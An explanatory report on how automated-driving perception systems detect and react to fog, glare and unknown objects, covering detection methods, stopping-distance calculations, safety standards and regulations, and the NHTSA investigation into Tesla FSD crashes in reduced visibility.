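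SCONE did no better than WOODS in a later comparison on CIFAR-10 by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (78.8% against 80.1% on noisy images). The extra training images came from other classes, so they probably lacked the noisy images of known classes that SCONE is meant to learn from. If so, a car maker would have to collect images of fog before SCONE could help with it.

A fleet can do that easily, but its mixture will be very different from the one in the digit test because unknown objects are rare on most roads. If one image in 10,000 contains one, a rule that pushes as many unlabelled images as possible above 0 acts almost entirely on familiar scenes, which then depend almost entirely on the margin for protection.

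### Following the weather batch by batch

DART leaves the trained network unchanged and adapts only the detector while the system runs. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, start from the observation that fog or noise shifts a network's internal values for known and unknown objects alike. A boundary drawn in clear weather ends up in the wrong place, but the two groups often remain apart. DART tries to follow them as they move:

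1. It scores the first batch of images with MSP and cuts the scores into two groups at the point that separates them best.
2. It averages the network's internal values in each group. The two averages, called prototypes, represent known and unknown images.
3. It scores each image in the next batch by its distance from the two prototypes, then divides the batch again.
4. It drops outliers, computes new averages and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its new average.

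The score is

1 − (distance to known) / (distance to known + distance to unknown)

An image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the unknown one scores 0.75, so DART treats it as known. DART computes this score at several layers of the network and averages the results, because blur and noise disturb different layers. Every tenth batch, it also checks whether the prototypes have changed places and swaps them back if so.

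Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of damage at the highest strength to both known and unknown images, including fog, snow and frost.

| Test with damaged images | AUROC, DART | AUROC, best rival | New classes accepted, DART | New classes accepted, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1% | 80.0% (ODIN) | 19.2% | 59.3% (ODIN) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 83.6% (OODD) | 52.7% | 54.4% (OODD) |

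The reported gain of 9.04 points is for ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, DART accepted slightly fewer new-class images than OODD but had a clearly lower AUROC. Results also varied between sets of unknown images, from 66.6% for ImageNet-O, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, to 99.4% for textures.

DART needs very little memory or computation, which suits a vehicle. But it doesn't correct the classifier's errors, so it may accept a pedestrian in fog whom the classifier has labelled as a car.

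### Would a car's video suit DART?

In the main tests, each batch contained 100 known and 100 unknown images. A camera recording 30 frames a second fills a batch of 200 in about seven seconds, and on most drives none of those frames will show an unknown object. DART still divides the batch into known and unknown groups, so its "unknown" prototype could come to represent the least typical known frames, such as those from a tunnel.

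Lee and colleagues varied the share of known images in each batch, using photographs of plants and animals as the unknown images. AUROC was 96.5% when half of each batch was known and 93.9% at 80%, but only 70.3% at 90%. They then started the detector with five balanced batches and updated the prototypes more slowly. AUROC rose to 96.2% with 90% known images and was 89.2% with 99%. At the standard batch size, those five batches contain 500 unknown images, which a car maker would have to supply.

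Processing single frames is also possible. After a balanced warm-up of 20 images, AUROC was above 90% for three of the five sets of unknown images but only 68.7% for Places, a set of scene photographs.

DART also assumes that the same weather affects known and unknown objects equally. When Lee and colleagues damaged the known images heavily and the unknown ones less, AUROC fell below 0.4%, which means the detector almost always rated a known image as more likely to be unknown than an unknown one. Lee and colleagues consider such uneven damage unlikely when both kinds of object appear in the same surroundings.

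Fog can produce something similar within one frame, because contrast falls with distance. A crate 30 metres away may be fairly clear while a pedestrian at 100 metres is faint. DART scores whole images, so this wouldn't matter for a detector that only flags unusual scenes. It would matter if engineers applied DART to each object separately, as a planner would need in order to steer around the crate.

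Sudden changes are another difficulty. If the prototypes move a fifth of the way per batch, they cover about two-thirds of a shift in five batches, or roughly half a minute of video. Glare on a bend may last two seconds, so it could end before the prototypes adapt. DART stayed accurate in tests where the type of damage changed partway through the stream, so it may tolerate some delay. Smaller batches would shorten the delay but make the averages less reliable.

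### Checking the parts of an object

CoOD, the method in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looks at pieces of an object. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, and CLIP locates those parts in the image. CoOD blurs everything except one part, asks how well that part fits its description, and repeats this for the others. The first half of its score is

probability of the class × average probability of its parts

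Suppose a clear pedestrian gets 0.8 for the class and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for head, torso and legs. The parts average 0.8, and multiplying that by the class probability gives 0.64. A dog that the model calls a pedestrian with probability 0.6, and whose parts average 0.4, gets 0.24. The second half of the score compares the arrangement of the parts with their arrangement in a small sample of training images, to catch objects with familiar parts in the wrong places, such as a cup with its handle on the inside.

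In principle, this could help with changed conditions, since a pedestrian has a head above a torso in any light. In the paper's hardest test, the known classes appeared as sketches, renditions and other unusual pictures, while the new classes appeared as ordinary photographs. CoOD's AUROC was 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for MCM, which adapts MSP to CLIP. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, CoOD also accepted 58.1% of the images from new classes. Its lead was less consistent on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles. With 104 classes, CoOD reached 93.6%, below the 95.1% of the older ODIN.

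CoOD relies on the parts being visible. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs, or fog that blurs head and torso together, lowers the average for a known object much as a wrong part does for an unknown one. The full version processes only 1.5 images a second on a powerful server, so a car at 50 km/h travels more than nine metres between checks. A faster version processes 85 images a second, but its AUROC on the hardest test was 68.3%, so it loses most of the gain over MCM.

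### Both aims in a road scene

In a road image, fog may cover the whole frame while an unknown object occupies a small part of it. Semantic segmentation suits this case because the model assigns a class to every pixel, and a detector can give each pixel a suspicion score. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) aim for low scores on pixels of known classes in any weather and high scores on pixels of unknown objects.

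In experiments, training for one aim often harmed the other. Networks trained to cope with new surroundings tended to miss unknown objects, and some missed more of them than networks without such training. Networks trained to find unknown objects became too uncertain about known ones in changed conditions. Simply combining the two kinds of training solved only part of the problem. The network coped with changes to the whole image, such as weather, but flagged cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes as unknown.

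Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the training images. Methods for handling new conditions alter the whole image, while methods for detecting unknown objects alter single objects, often by pasting one in from another photograph. A network trained on these images can learn to treat any odd-looking object as unknown.

To fix this, they generate pictures in which both kinds of change occur together. They paste the outline of a new object into the label map of a street scene, then have an image generator redraw the whole scene from that map. A text prompt sets the place, time and weather, so the new object and the cars around it appear in the same snow or evening light, and the known objects also change in appearance. A separate filter removes pictures in which the generator drew no new object or drew a known one by mistake.

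Training then compares scores between three groups of pixels: known objects in the original image, known objects in the generated one, and unknown objects. Two loss terms push the unknown pixels to score higher than each known group by some margin, and a third penalizes the generated known pixels for scoring higher than the originals.

In an invented example, a clear pedestrian scores 1, the same pedestrian in generated fog scores 2.5, and a dog, the unknown object, scores 3. Unknown pixels must score at least 2 higher than known ones. The dog is 2 above the clear pedestrian but only 0.5 above the foggy one, which adds a penalty of 1.5. If the third margin, which limits the gap between the two pedestrians, is 0, their difference adds another 1.5. Lowering the foggy pedestrian's score to 1 removes both penalties. Outlier exposure has no comparable term for known objects in fog.

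Like DUL, the method separates detecting unknown objects from labelling. It first freezes the network and trains a separate set of weights for the suspicion score, then adjusts the shared features for both tasks. Gao and colleagues report the best results at the time for both detection and labelling on four road benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, ACDC-POC, adds generated objects to driving photographs taken in bad weather.

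The BRAVO challenge, a 2024 competition for road-scene segmentation, also scored accuracy and calibration under changed conditions separately from the detection of object classes absent from training. This makes a weakness in one harder to miss when a system does well on the other.

Generated training scenes can still leave gaps because the outlines that researchers paste into them come from a finite collection of objects. In one experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network learned "keyboard", "porcupine" and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for that third class. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. Similarly, training on generated crates and sofas may do little to help a network flag a dog.

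### Where the two aims really conflict

Most of the conflict seems to come from current methods. Outlier exposure uses one output both to classify the input and to flag unknown objects, and the lower limit on the error applies to detectors of that kind. DUL and the road-scene method use a separate output for each job, and the reported trade-off then largely disappears. Schmidt and colleagues' fog tests also suggest that the method matters, because only one of their two networks flagged many more normal pixels in fog.

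Separate outputs still share the same features, which may lack the information needed to flag unknown objects. In the paper on wrong questions, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart was shown dogs. It was about 95% accurate on its own three classes, but a feature-distance detector separated the dogs from the known images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. As in the earlier example of a cat among dogs and vehicles, training hadn't required the network to learn the difference. Conditions hadn't changed, so better handling of weather wouldn't fix this failure.

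Larger models trained on more varied images learn more of the missing distinctions, but slowly. The test classifier for the largest model in the study was trained on examples of both known and new classes, an advantage no real detector has, but its AUROC was still more than five points short of perfect.

The paper argues more firmly against using a model's confidence to detect weather itself. Engineers design networks and choose training images so that the output doesn't change with harmless differences in appearance. The better they succeed, the less the output can show about the weather. Someone who wants to flag fog as well as unknown objects should therefore use a separate weather detector, as Schmidt and colleagues did.

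In thick enough fog, even a better model cannot resolve the conflict. A child and a large dog 200 metres away may produce the same few grey pixels, and if they do, no detector can accept one and flag the other. At 30 metres, much more of the contrast survives, so a failure to tell them apart is more likely due to the model or its training.

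## When changed conditions become a hazard, and which reaction fits

A car that can't tell a child from a dog 200 metres ahead isn't in danger yet. At 90 km/h it needs about 65 metres to stop, so the model has more than five seconds to improve on its first answer before the car must brake. Missing the child altogether at 40 metres could be fatal. Whether fog is a hazard depends on the car's speed and what the planner does, as well as on the model's output, but an ID or OOD label includes no information about speed or the planner's actions.

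### From fog to injury

Several things have to go wrong before fog injures anyone. The table follows a pedestrian standing in the car's lane.

| Step | What happens | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions cause an error | the model misses the pedestrian in fog | training on foggy images; a sensor that fog affects less, such as radar |
| The error persists | the model goes on missing the pedestrian for a second or more | tracking objects between frames; comparing sensors; a monitor |
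| The car behaves unsafely | it keeps driving at 90 km/h | a planner that limits speed to what the sensors can cover |
| The behaviour causes harm | the car hits the pedestrian | late emergency braking; the pedestrian jumping clear; a lower impact speed |

Image benchmarks don't measure how long an error lasts, because they score each picture once. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures 15 frames in half a second. If a model misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of 15 misses in a row is one in a million billion. But consecutive frames show the same pedestrian through the same fog, so misses tend to cluster. Suppose the model never detects 2% of pedestrians and misses each of the others in 8.2% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing a pedestrian for the whole half-second is now 2%.

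If the model misses a pedestrian in scattered frames, tracking software can fill the gaps by carrying earlier detections forward, but it can't help if the model has never detected the pedestrian.

### Triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies

ISO 21448 has terms for this chain. A triggering condition is a condition in a driving scenario, such as fog or low sun, that sets off a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A functional insufficiency is the weakness that the condition exposes. It can be an insufficiency of specification, where engineers specified the wrong behaviour or left something out, or a performance insufficiency, where a component falls short of what they specified.

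Suppose a car driving at 90 km/h in fog hits a pedestrian because it can detect people only within 50 metres. If the engineers specified a range of 80 metres, the model has a performance insufficiency, and the natural remedy is a better model. If they accepted 50 metres but didn't require the car to slow down, the model meets its specification but the specification is inadequate, and the natural remedy is a speed limit.

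Fog is therefore a triggering condition for some cars but not others. It can be one even for a model trained on plenty of fog, if the model still fails in it. Some triggering conditions involve no shift, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer in good light.

The standard has developers look for triggering conditions, judge whether the system's response to each is acceptable, and evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Fog alone is a known condition, but developers may well not have listed fog combined with a fallen crate and a dirty lens. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, extends the approach to components like the perception model and has developers consider what an inadequate output would make the vehicle do.

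### How fast a car can drive in fog

A car with a reaction delay t and a braking deceleration a, travelling at speed v, needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 90 km/h (25 m/s) covers 12.5 metres before it begins to brake and 52 metres while braking, about 65 metres in all. Solving the equation for speed gives the fastest the car can go and still stop within its detection range R:

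v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

If fog cuts the range to 50 metres, the limit is about 78 km/h. At 20 metres it is about 46 km/h.

| Detection range | Highest speed, braking at 6 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Impact speed if the car stays at 90 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 95 km/h | none, the car stops in time |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 65 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 49 km/h | 73 km/h |
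| 20 m | 46 km/h | 39 km/h | 83 km/h |

Slowing down is a middle option between using the input as if nothing had changed and refusing to use it. At 78 km/h, the model can miss everything beyond 50 metres without endangering a stationary pedestrian. To choose a safe speed, the car has to estimate how far away the model can still detect objects, but it doesn't have to decide whether a foggy frame is in-distribution.

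The calculation also covers errors that persist across frames, because they lengthen the delay. If the model takes another half-second to find a pedestrian who has come within 50 metres, t rises to 1 second and the limit drops from 78 to 69 km/h.

The formula is simple and in some ways optimistic. A pedestrian in a dark coat disappears into fog sooner than a lorry with its lights on, so R has to be the range for the object that is hardest to detect among those the car must avoid. Someone walking in from the side leaves the car less distance to stop than someone already in the lane. Damp roads reduce braking, which is one reason for the column at 4 m/s².

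Glare needs a different calculation, because the camera's range may drop almost to zero for a couple of seconds. Suppose the road was clear for 100 metres when the sun hit the lens. At a steady 90 km/h, the car covers 50 metres in two seconds and has 50 metres of checked road left, but needs 65 to stop. If it brakes gently at 4 m/s² during those two seconds, it covers 42 metres and slows to 61 km/h. It then has 58 metres left and needs about 33. Braking this way protects the car against anything that was standing in the road before the glare began, but not against the pedestrian in the glare frame if that person stepped out afterwards. To guard against that, the car needs a second sensor or a lower speed on the approach.

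### Writing weather and light into the ODD

Manufacturers need a way to state the conditions a system is designed for. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing operational design domains, sorts them into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Environmental conditions include rain, snow, wind, illumination and airborne particles, a category that includes fog, dust and smoke. Illumination includes the sun's position, which matters because "daylight" alone does not distinguish driving into the sun's glare from driving with the sun behind the car.

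Aviation uses the concept slightly differently. Dario and colleagues point out that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD for a particular AI component, so a runway finder can have a narrower ODD than the aircraft that carries it. In its 2024 guidance, EASA also asks for a check that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and for a warning to the user when they don't.

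A written limit is useful only if the vehicle can detect when it has crossed that limit, which the runway finder's ODD monitor couldn't do for fog. Because fog also thickens gradually, an ODD that permits "light fog" needs to define it with a measurement, such as visibility in metres, or two engineers will interpret the limit differently.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its own speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the version in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

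Much of the regulation amounts to the stopping-distance rule. The system must adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather, and its highest permitted speed at any moment depends on its sensors' capability and the environment. Up to that speed, it must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane. A system that can see only 50 metres in fog therefore has to slow down, even if every object it reports is correct.

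Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation, so a designer who wants to keep emergency braking in reserve can't plan on the example's 6 m/s². At 4 m/s², the maximum speed for a 50-metre range is 65 km/h.

If the weather no longer allows operation, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over. It must keep driving and may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for instance because something blocks the road. It must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver has not responded after at least 10 seconds, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and brings the car to a halt, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². It may begin sooner if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

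At a constant 90 km/h, the car covers 250 metres in those 10 seconds and another 78 while stopping. In fog that limits its sensors to 50 metres, it would travel more than six times its sensor range. The model still has to handle the fog after flagging it, because the car depends on the outputs flagged as unreliable until someone takes the wheel. The system has to request a driver takeover before conditions exceed what it can handle, and slow down while it waits.

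The regulation also requires a continuous self-check of detection range. After start-up, for example, the sensors must have detected at least one object as far away as the declared range. This is closer to a useful fog monitor than a yes-or-no score is, because the result is in metres. However, an empty road and a road hidden by fog can both produce no distant detections. A car with a good map could check whether it detects the signs and barriers shown on the map.

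GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an amendment adopted in June 2025. It mainly restricts where the car may change lanes.

### The rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a legal analysis written shortly before the vote. The UN Regulation binds the parties that apply it, which are expected to include the EU and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can adopt through their own laws. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an ODD, including those that sometimes hand control back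 to a person.

The binding version, draft Regulation 185, isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft template, says the manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including weather and lighting. The rules set no numerical performance limits. Instead, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system carries no unreasonable risk, and keeps monitoring the system in service. The standard is a competent and careful human driver, who would slow down in fog.

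One organisation proposed adding animals to the draft regulation's definition of "other road user", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* (2026). Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. They put off the question, but noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A manufacturer could hardly defend hitting a dog by saying that the model had no label for it.

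Governments are still working on guidance for what happens outside the ODD. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new wording suits weather better because fog can form without anyone breaking a rule.

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the European Commission amended them in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if its driver fails to take over, as under Regulation 157.

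### Inside or outside the ODD, accurate or not

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is claimed to work, while model scope is the set in which the model is actually accurate. The two sets can differ, so a condition may be in both, in neither, only in the ODD, or only in the model scope.

| | Model accurate | Model not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Keep driving, at a speed that suits the detection range | Slow down, rely on other sensors, hand over or stop; afterwards, correct the design |
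| Outside the ODD | Hand over or stop without hurry; keep the data as evidence for a wider ODD | Leave as soon as that is safe, with extra distance and lower speed until then |

If a model fails in fog that is within the car's operational design domain (ODD), the failure is both a run-time event and a design defect. The car has to react within seconds, and the manufacturer then has to explain why a system sold for use in fog fails in it. If engineers treat each such failure only as an alarm to handle on the road, they may miss a fault that affects every car of that type.

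ISO 21448 groups possible remedies under headings that include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority. Removing fog from the ODD is a restriction. It takes less work than building a better model, but it only moves the case to the lower row of the table. The fog is still as thick and the model as inaccurate, so the restriction improves safety only if the car can recognise fog early enough to act.

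The animal and glare frames usually belong in the upper right cell too. No manufacturer can guarantee that roads will be free of animals, and a system that works by day on ordinary roads will eventually drive toward the sun. Narrowing the ODD to exclude either condition is hardly practical, so the remaining options are better sensing and more cautious driving.

Even when the model works well outside the ODD, it is right to discard its outputs at the time, because nobody has yet gathered the evidence to justify relying on them. If the records show that the model works well over thousands of foggy kilometres, the manufacturer can ask to extend the ODD.

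While driving, the car can often measure which row it is in but can only estimate the column, so its reaction has to depend on probabilities.

### When a reaction is worth its own danger

Let p be the chance that the model is making a dangerous error, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of the reaction, including any danger the reaction creates. If the reaction would prevent the harm, the car should react when

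p × H > C

This p is much smaller than the error rates in image tests. If a model misses 5% of obstacles for long enough to matter, and an obstacle is present 1 time in 10,000 on a stretch of road, p is 1 in 200,000. But p rises sharply if there is another sign of trouble, such as a radar echo where the camera shows nothing.

When several reactions are available, the car should pick the one with the lowest p × (harm that remains) + C. The next table uses invented units. Slowing down leaves a quarter of the harm and has a low C, while stopping in the lane removes the harm but has a high C because it is dangerous in itself.

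| Reaction | Harm that remains | Cost of reacting | Total at p = 0.05% | Total at p = 0.5% | Total at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 100 |
| Slow down | 250 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 26 |
| Stop in the lane | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The car should carry on while p is below about 0.13%, slow down when p is between 0.13% and 7.6%, and stop above that. If stopping were the only possible reaction, the car should carry on at full speed until p reached 2%. Adding the option to slow down makes the car react earlier and stop less often. A detector with a single threshold can't distinguish all three cases, so a planner needs the detector's score or at least two thresholds.

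Fog makes the model less reliable, but it also makes stopping, the most drastic reaction, more dangerous. Suppose a human driver is following at 90 km/h, can see 50 metres, and takes one second to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car has slowed to 46 km/h, the follower needs about 25 metres to match its speed, which is less than the distance they can see. If the automated car has stopped in the lane, the follower needs 77 metres and hits it at about 65 km/h. In clear air the follower would have seen it in time. A rule that sets C once, for good weather, will therefore stop the car too readily in fog.

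A hard shoulder reduces C considerably. Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre must end where risk is lowest under the circumstances. Handing over to the driver is harder to evaluate, because it does not reduce the risk during the 10 or more seconds before the driver responds.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

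The cost rule applies to one decision. To judge a monitor over many, Guerin and colleagues compare the vehicle with the monitor, the vehicle without it, and an imaginary vehicle whose perception is perfect. Let S be a vehicle's safety score and M its progress with its task, both added up over what happens after an output and averaged over the ODD:

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

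residual hazard = S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored vehicle. If S is 1.00 with perfect perception, 0.90 without a monitor and 0.96 with one, the safety gain is 0.06 and the residual hazard is 0.04, out of a total hazard of 0.10. But if the monitor's alarms make the car stop in fast traffic, S might drop to 0.87. The safety gain would then be −0.03, meaning the car would be safer without the monitor, which a count of caught errors can't show.

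The definitions assume that the vehicle behaves safely whenever its perception is right. They do not cover a car that correctly reports everything within 50 metres and still drives at 90 km/h. A monitor's residual hazard can therefore be zero even when the vehicle's specification is dangerous.

Nobody can compute these scores exactly, because that would require a full model of how each output affects the world. Guerin and colleagues recommend using a labelled test set that represents the ODD, along with an explicit rule for estimating the safety and progress that result from each output. Dario and colleagues simplify further by treating each image separately, so the three measures become the shares of images whose outputs are wrong and flagged, wrong and accepted, and right but flagged.

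In the heaviest fog, the image check reduced residual hazard from 29.3% to 1.2%, with an availability cost of 66.6%. The monitor of internal values left a residual hazard of 21.3%, with an availability cost of only 9.0%. The image check looks far safer because this version of the measure counts every reaction as harmless. If each reaction, needed or not, instead does a fraction c of the harm of an accepted error, the image check's net gain is 28.1 − 94.7c percentage points, since it reacts to 94.7% of images and catches errors in 28.1%. The other monitor's net gain is 8.0 − 17.0c. The image check has the larger net gain only when c is below about 0.26, and above about 0.30 it does more harm than having no monitor.

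Breaking off the approach is routine for a landing aircraft with fuel and a clear sky above the fog, so c is probably small. c could be much larger for a car that can only stop in its lane. The same monitor may therefore suit one vehicle but not the other, even with the same test results.

Simulation can show how a monitor changes a system's behaviour, which single images cannot. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor and count both the dangerous behaviour it prevents and its unnecessary interventions. One study of emergency drone landings gave each possible landing zone a safety score to compare the places where the drone landed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the three measures to a driving monitor in a scenario with a stopped car ahead.

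### Testing whether a shift is harmful

Some changes are too slow or too slight to react to in traffic. When a lens gets scratched over months or a supplier replaces a sensor, the question is whether the model has become worse. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning system should ignore shifts that barely affect performance and allow continuous checking without extra false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate fails the second requirement, because over 20 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

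Their method puts bounds around the model's original error rate and its current one, and warns when

lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerated increase

The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so an engineer can check them after each new image and stop at any time, but they are wider than the bounds for a single planned check.

Large increases in error show up much sooner than small ones. In the landing test, medium fog raised the error rate by about 6 percentage points and the strongest brightness raised it by about 40. A standard bound implies that confirming the increase would take about 430 labelled images in the fog and about 10 in the bright light, assuming one planned check and an exactly known original error rate. For continuous checking, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly derives an expected detection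 delay that falls as the increase in error grows.

How a test averages over time also affects how quickly it detects a change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the average error over all the data since monitoring began. If a car drives through 10,000 clear frames with 2% errors and then enters fog with 10%, the running average takes another 1,430 frames to pass 3%, or nearly 50 seconds of video. That delay is negligible for a scratched lens, but a car in fog needs to slow down long before then.

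Measuring errors also requires correct answers, and the car can get some of them from later frames. If the camera misses an object at 80 metres and detects it at 30, the earlier frames were wrong. This method doesn't count the objects that the camera never detects, which are the most dangerous ones.

Detectron, the test introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), doesn't need correct answers for the new data. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the original data and disagree with it on a new batch. If the new batch resembles the original data, the classifiers can't do much of one without failing at the other. If they disagree with the model often, the original data didn't determine what the answers for the new batch should be. For example, they might disagree with it on one or two of ten ordinary images, but on seven of ten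 foggy ones. In the paper's experiments, the test outperformed earlier methods, particularly with as few as ten test examples.

Disagreement shows that the training data would have allowed a different answer, but doesn't prove that the deployed model's answer is wrong. The test also requires training classifiers for each batch, so it should run in a workshop or data centre rather than a moving car. There it could support the in-service monitoring that the new UN rules require, by identifying which batches of images people should label first.

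## Fog, glare and rain on the road: what investigations and tests show

Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating crashes in which a Tesla drove into fog, glare or dust with its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system engaged. FSD is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. It steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

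Until mid-2021, Tesla's cars used radar as well as cameras. When the company began to drop radar, it also developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, meant to alert the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. In effect, this system is a detector for changed conditions, with the alert as its safety response.

### Four crashes, then nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation, citing four crashes. In one, the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. In March 2026 the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. The notice opening this stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), gives higher figures and describes the problem differently.

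| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimated) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents to examine |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Suspected defect | the system does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | the system does not detect that it is degraded and warn the driver appropriately |

Information on seven of the nine crashes came from mandatory crash reports or the press, and information on the other two came from the manufacturer. The number of injuries is unclear. NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injury, while FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, mentions two crashes with injuries besides the fatal one.

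The 2026 description moves the emphasis from handling to flagging. The natural defence under the 2024 wording would be that the car drives well enough in fog, but a car that detects hazards poorly in fog could still be acceptable under the new wording if it warned the driver in time.

### Alerts immediately before the crash

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. An alert that late is nearly useless, but some ways of scoring a detector would count it as a success. Suppose dust blinds a camera for the six seconds before a collision and the detector reacts only in the last half-second. The detector would pass a test of whether it reacted before the crash, but at 30 frames a second it would have caught only 15 of the 180 affected frames, or 8%. Neither result shows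 whether the driver had enough road left to stop.

Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are a known class, so a detector of new classes would probably not have flagged those frames, and a monitor of the model's output may have had no detection to examine. These crashes are therefore a good argument for monitoring the camera's condition as well as the model's output.

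Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it filed its report on the fatal crash of the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA suspects that both the original and the updated versions fail in glare and in airborne obscurants such as dust. In March it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

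NHTSA's closing notice for the first stage (2026) also mentions a different remedy, "direct photon-counting", which Tesla described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Working from rawer sensor data could help if ordinary image processing had thrown away detail that the sensor recorded, but it couldn't recover a pedestrian from pixels that the sun had already saturated. The glare frame might be either case, and the processed image alone wouldn't show which.

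### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 questions for Tesla. Question 7 is closely related to the dispute over handling and flagging. The agency asks which conditions the system recognises and keeps driving in, which it recognises and responds to by handing over control, and which it can't recognise. If the answer depends on severity, as it would for fog, Tesla must state the measurement or other factor that determines it.

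For conditions that lead to a handover, NHTSA wants several intervals:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the decision to disengage or carry on
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

Out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks report none of these. A detector that recognises fog in almost every image can still leave the driver too little time to react if the software waits for several seconds of consistent detections before it sounds an alert.

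In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the distances at which the system can detect objects, and those at which it can classify them, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A planner could use these distances to work out a safe speed. For two versions of the detection software, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency asks for the threshold, the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or airborne dust.

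The agency's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear. Wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and an exposure adjustment may deal with a bright light. This definition is sensible because it depends on the visibility problem that remains after the car has made such corrections. Two cars in the same shower could therefore be classified differently if one has a worn wiper in front of its camera.

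In Question 4, NHTSA asks for the messages, test records and safety assessments behind a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

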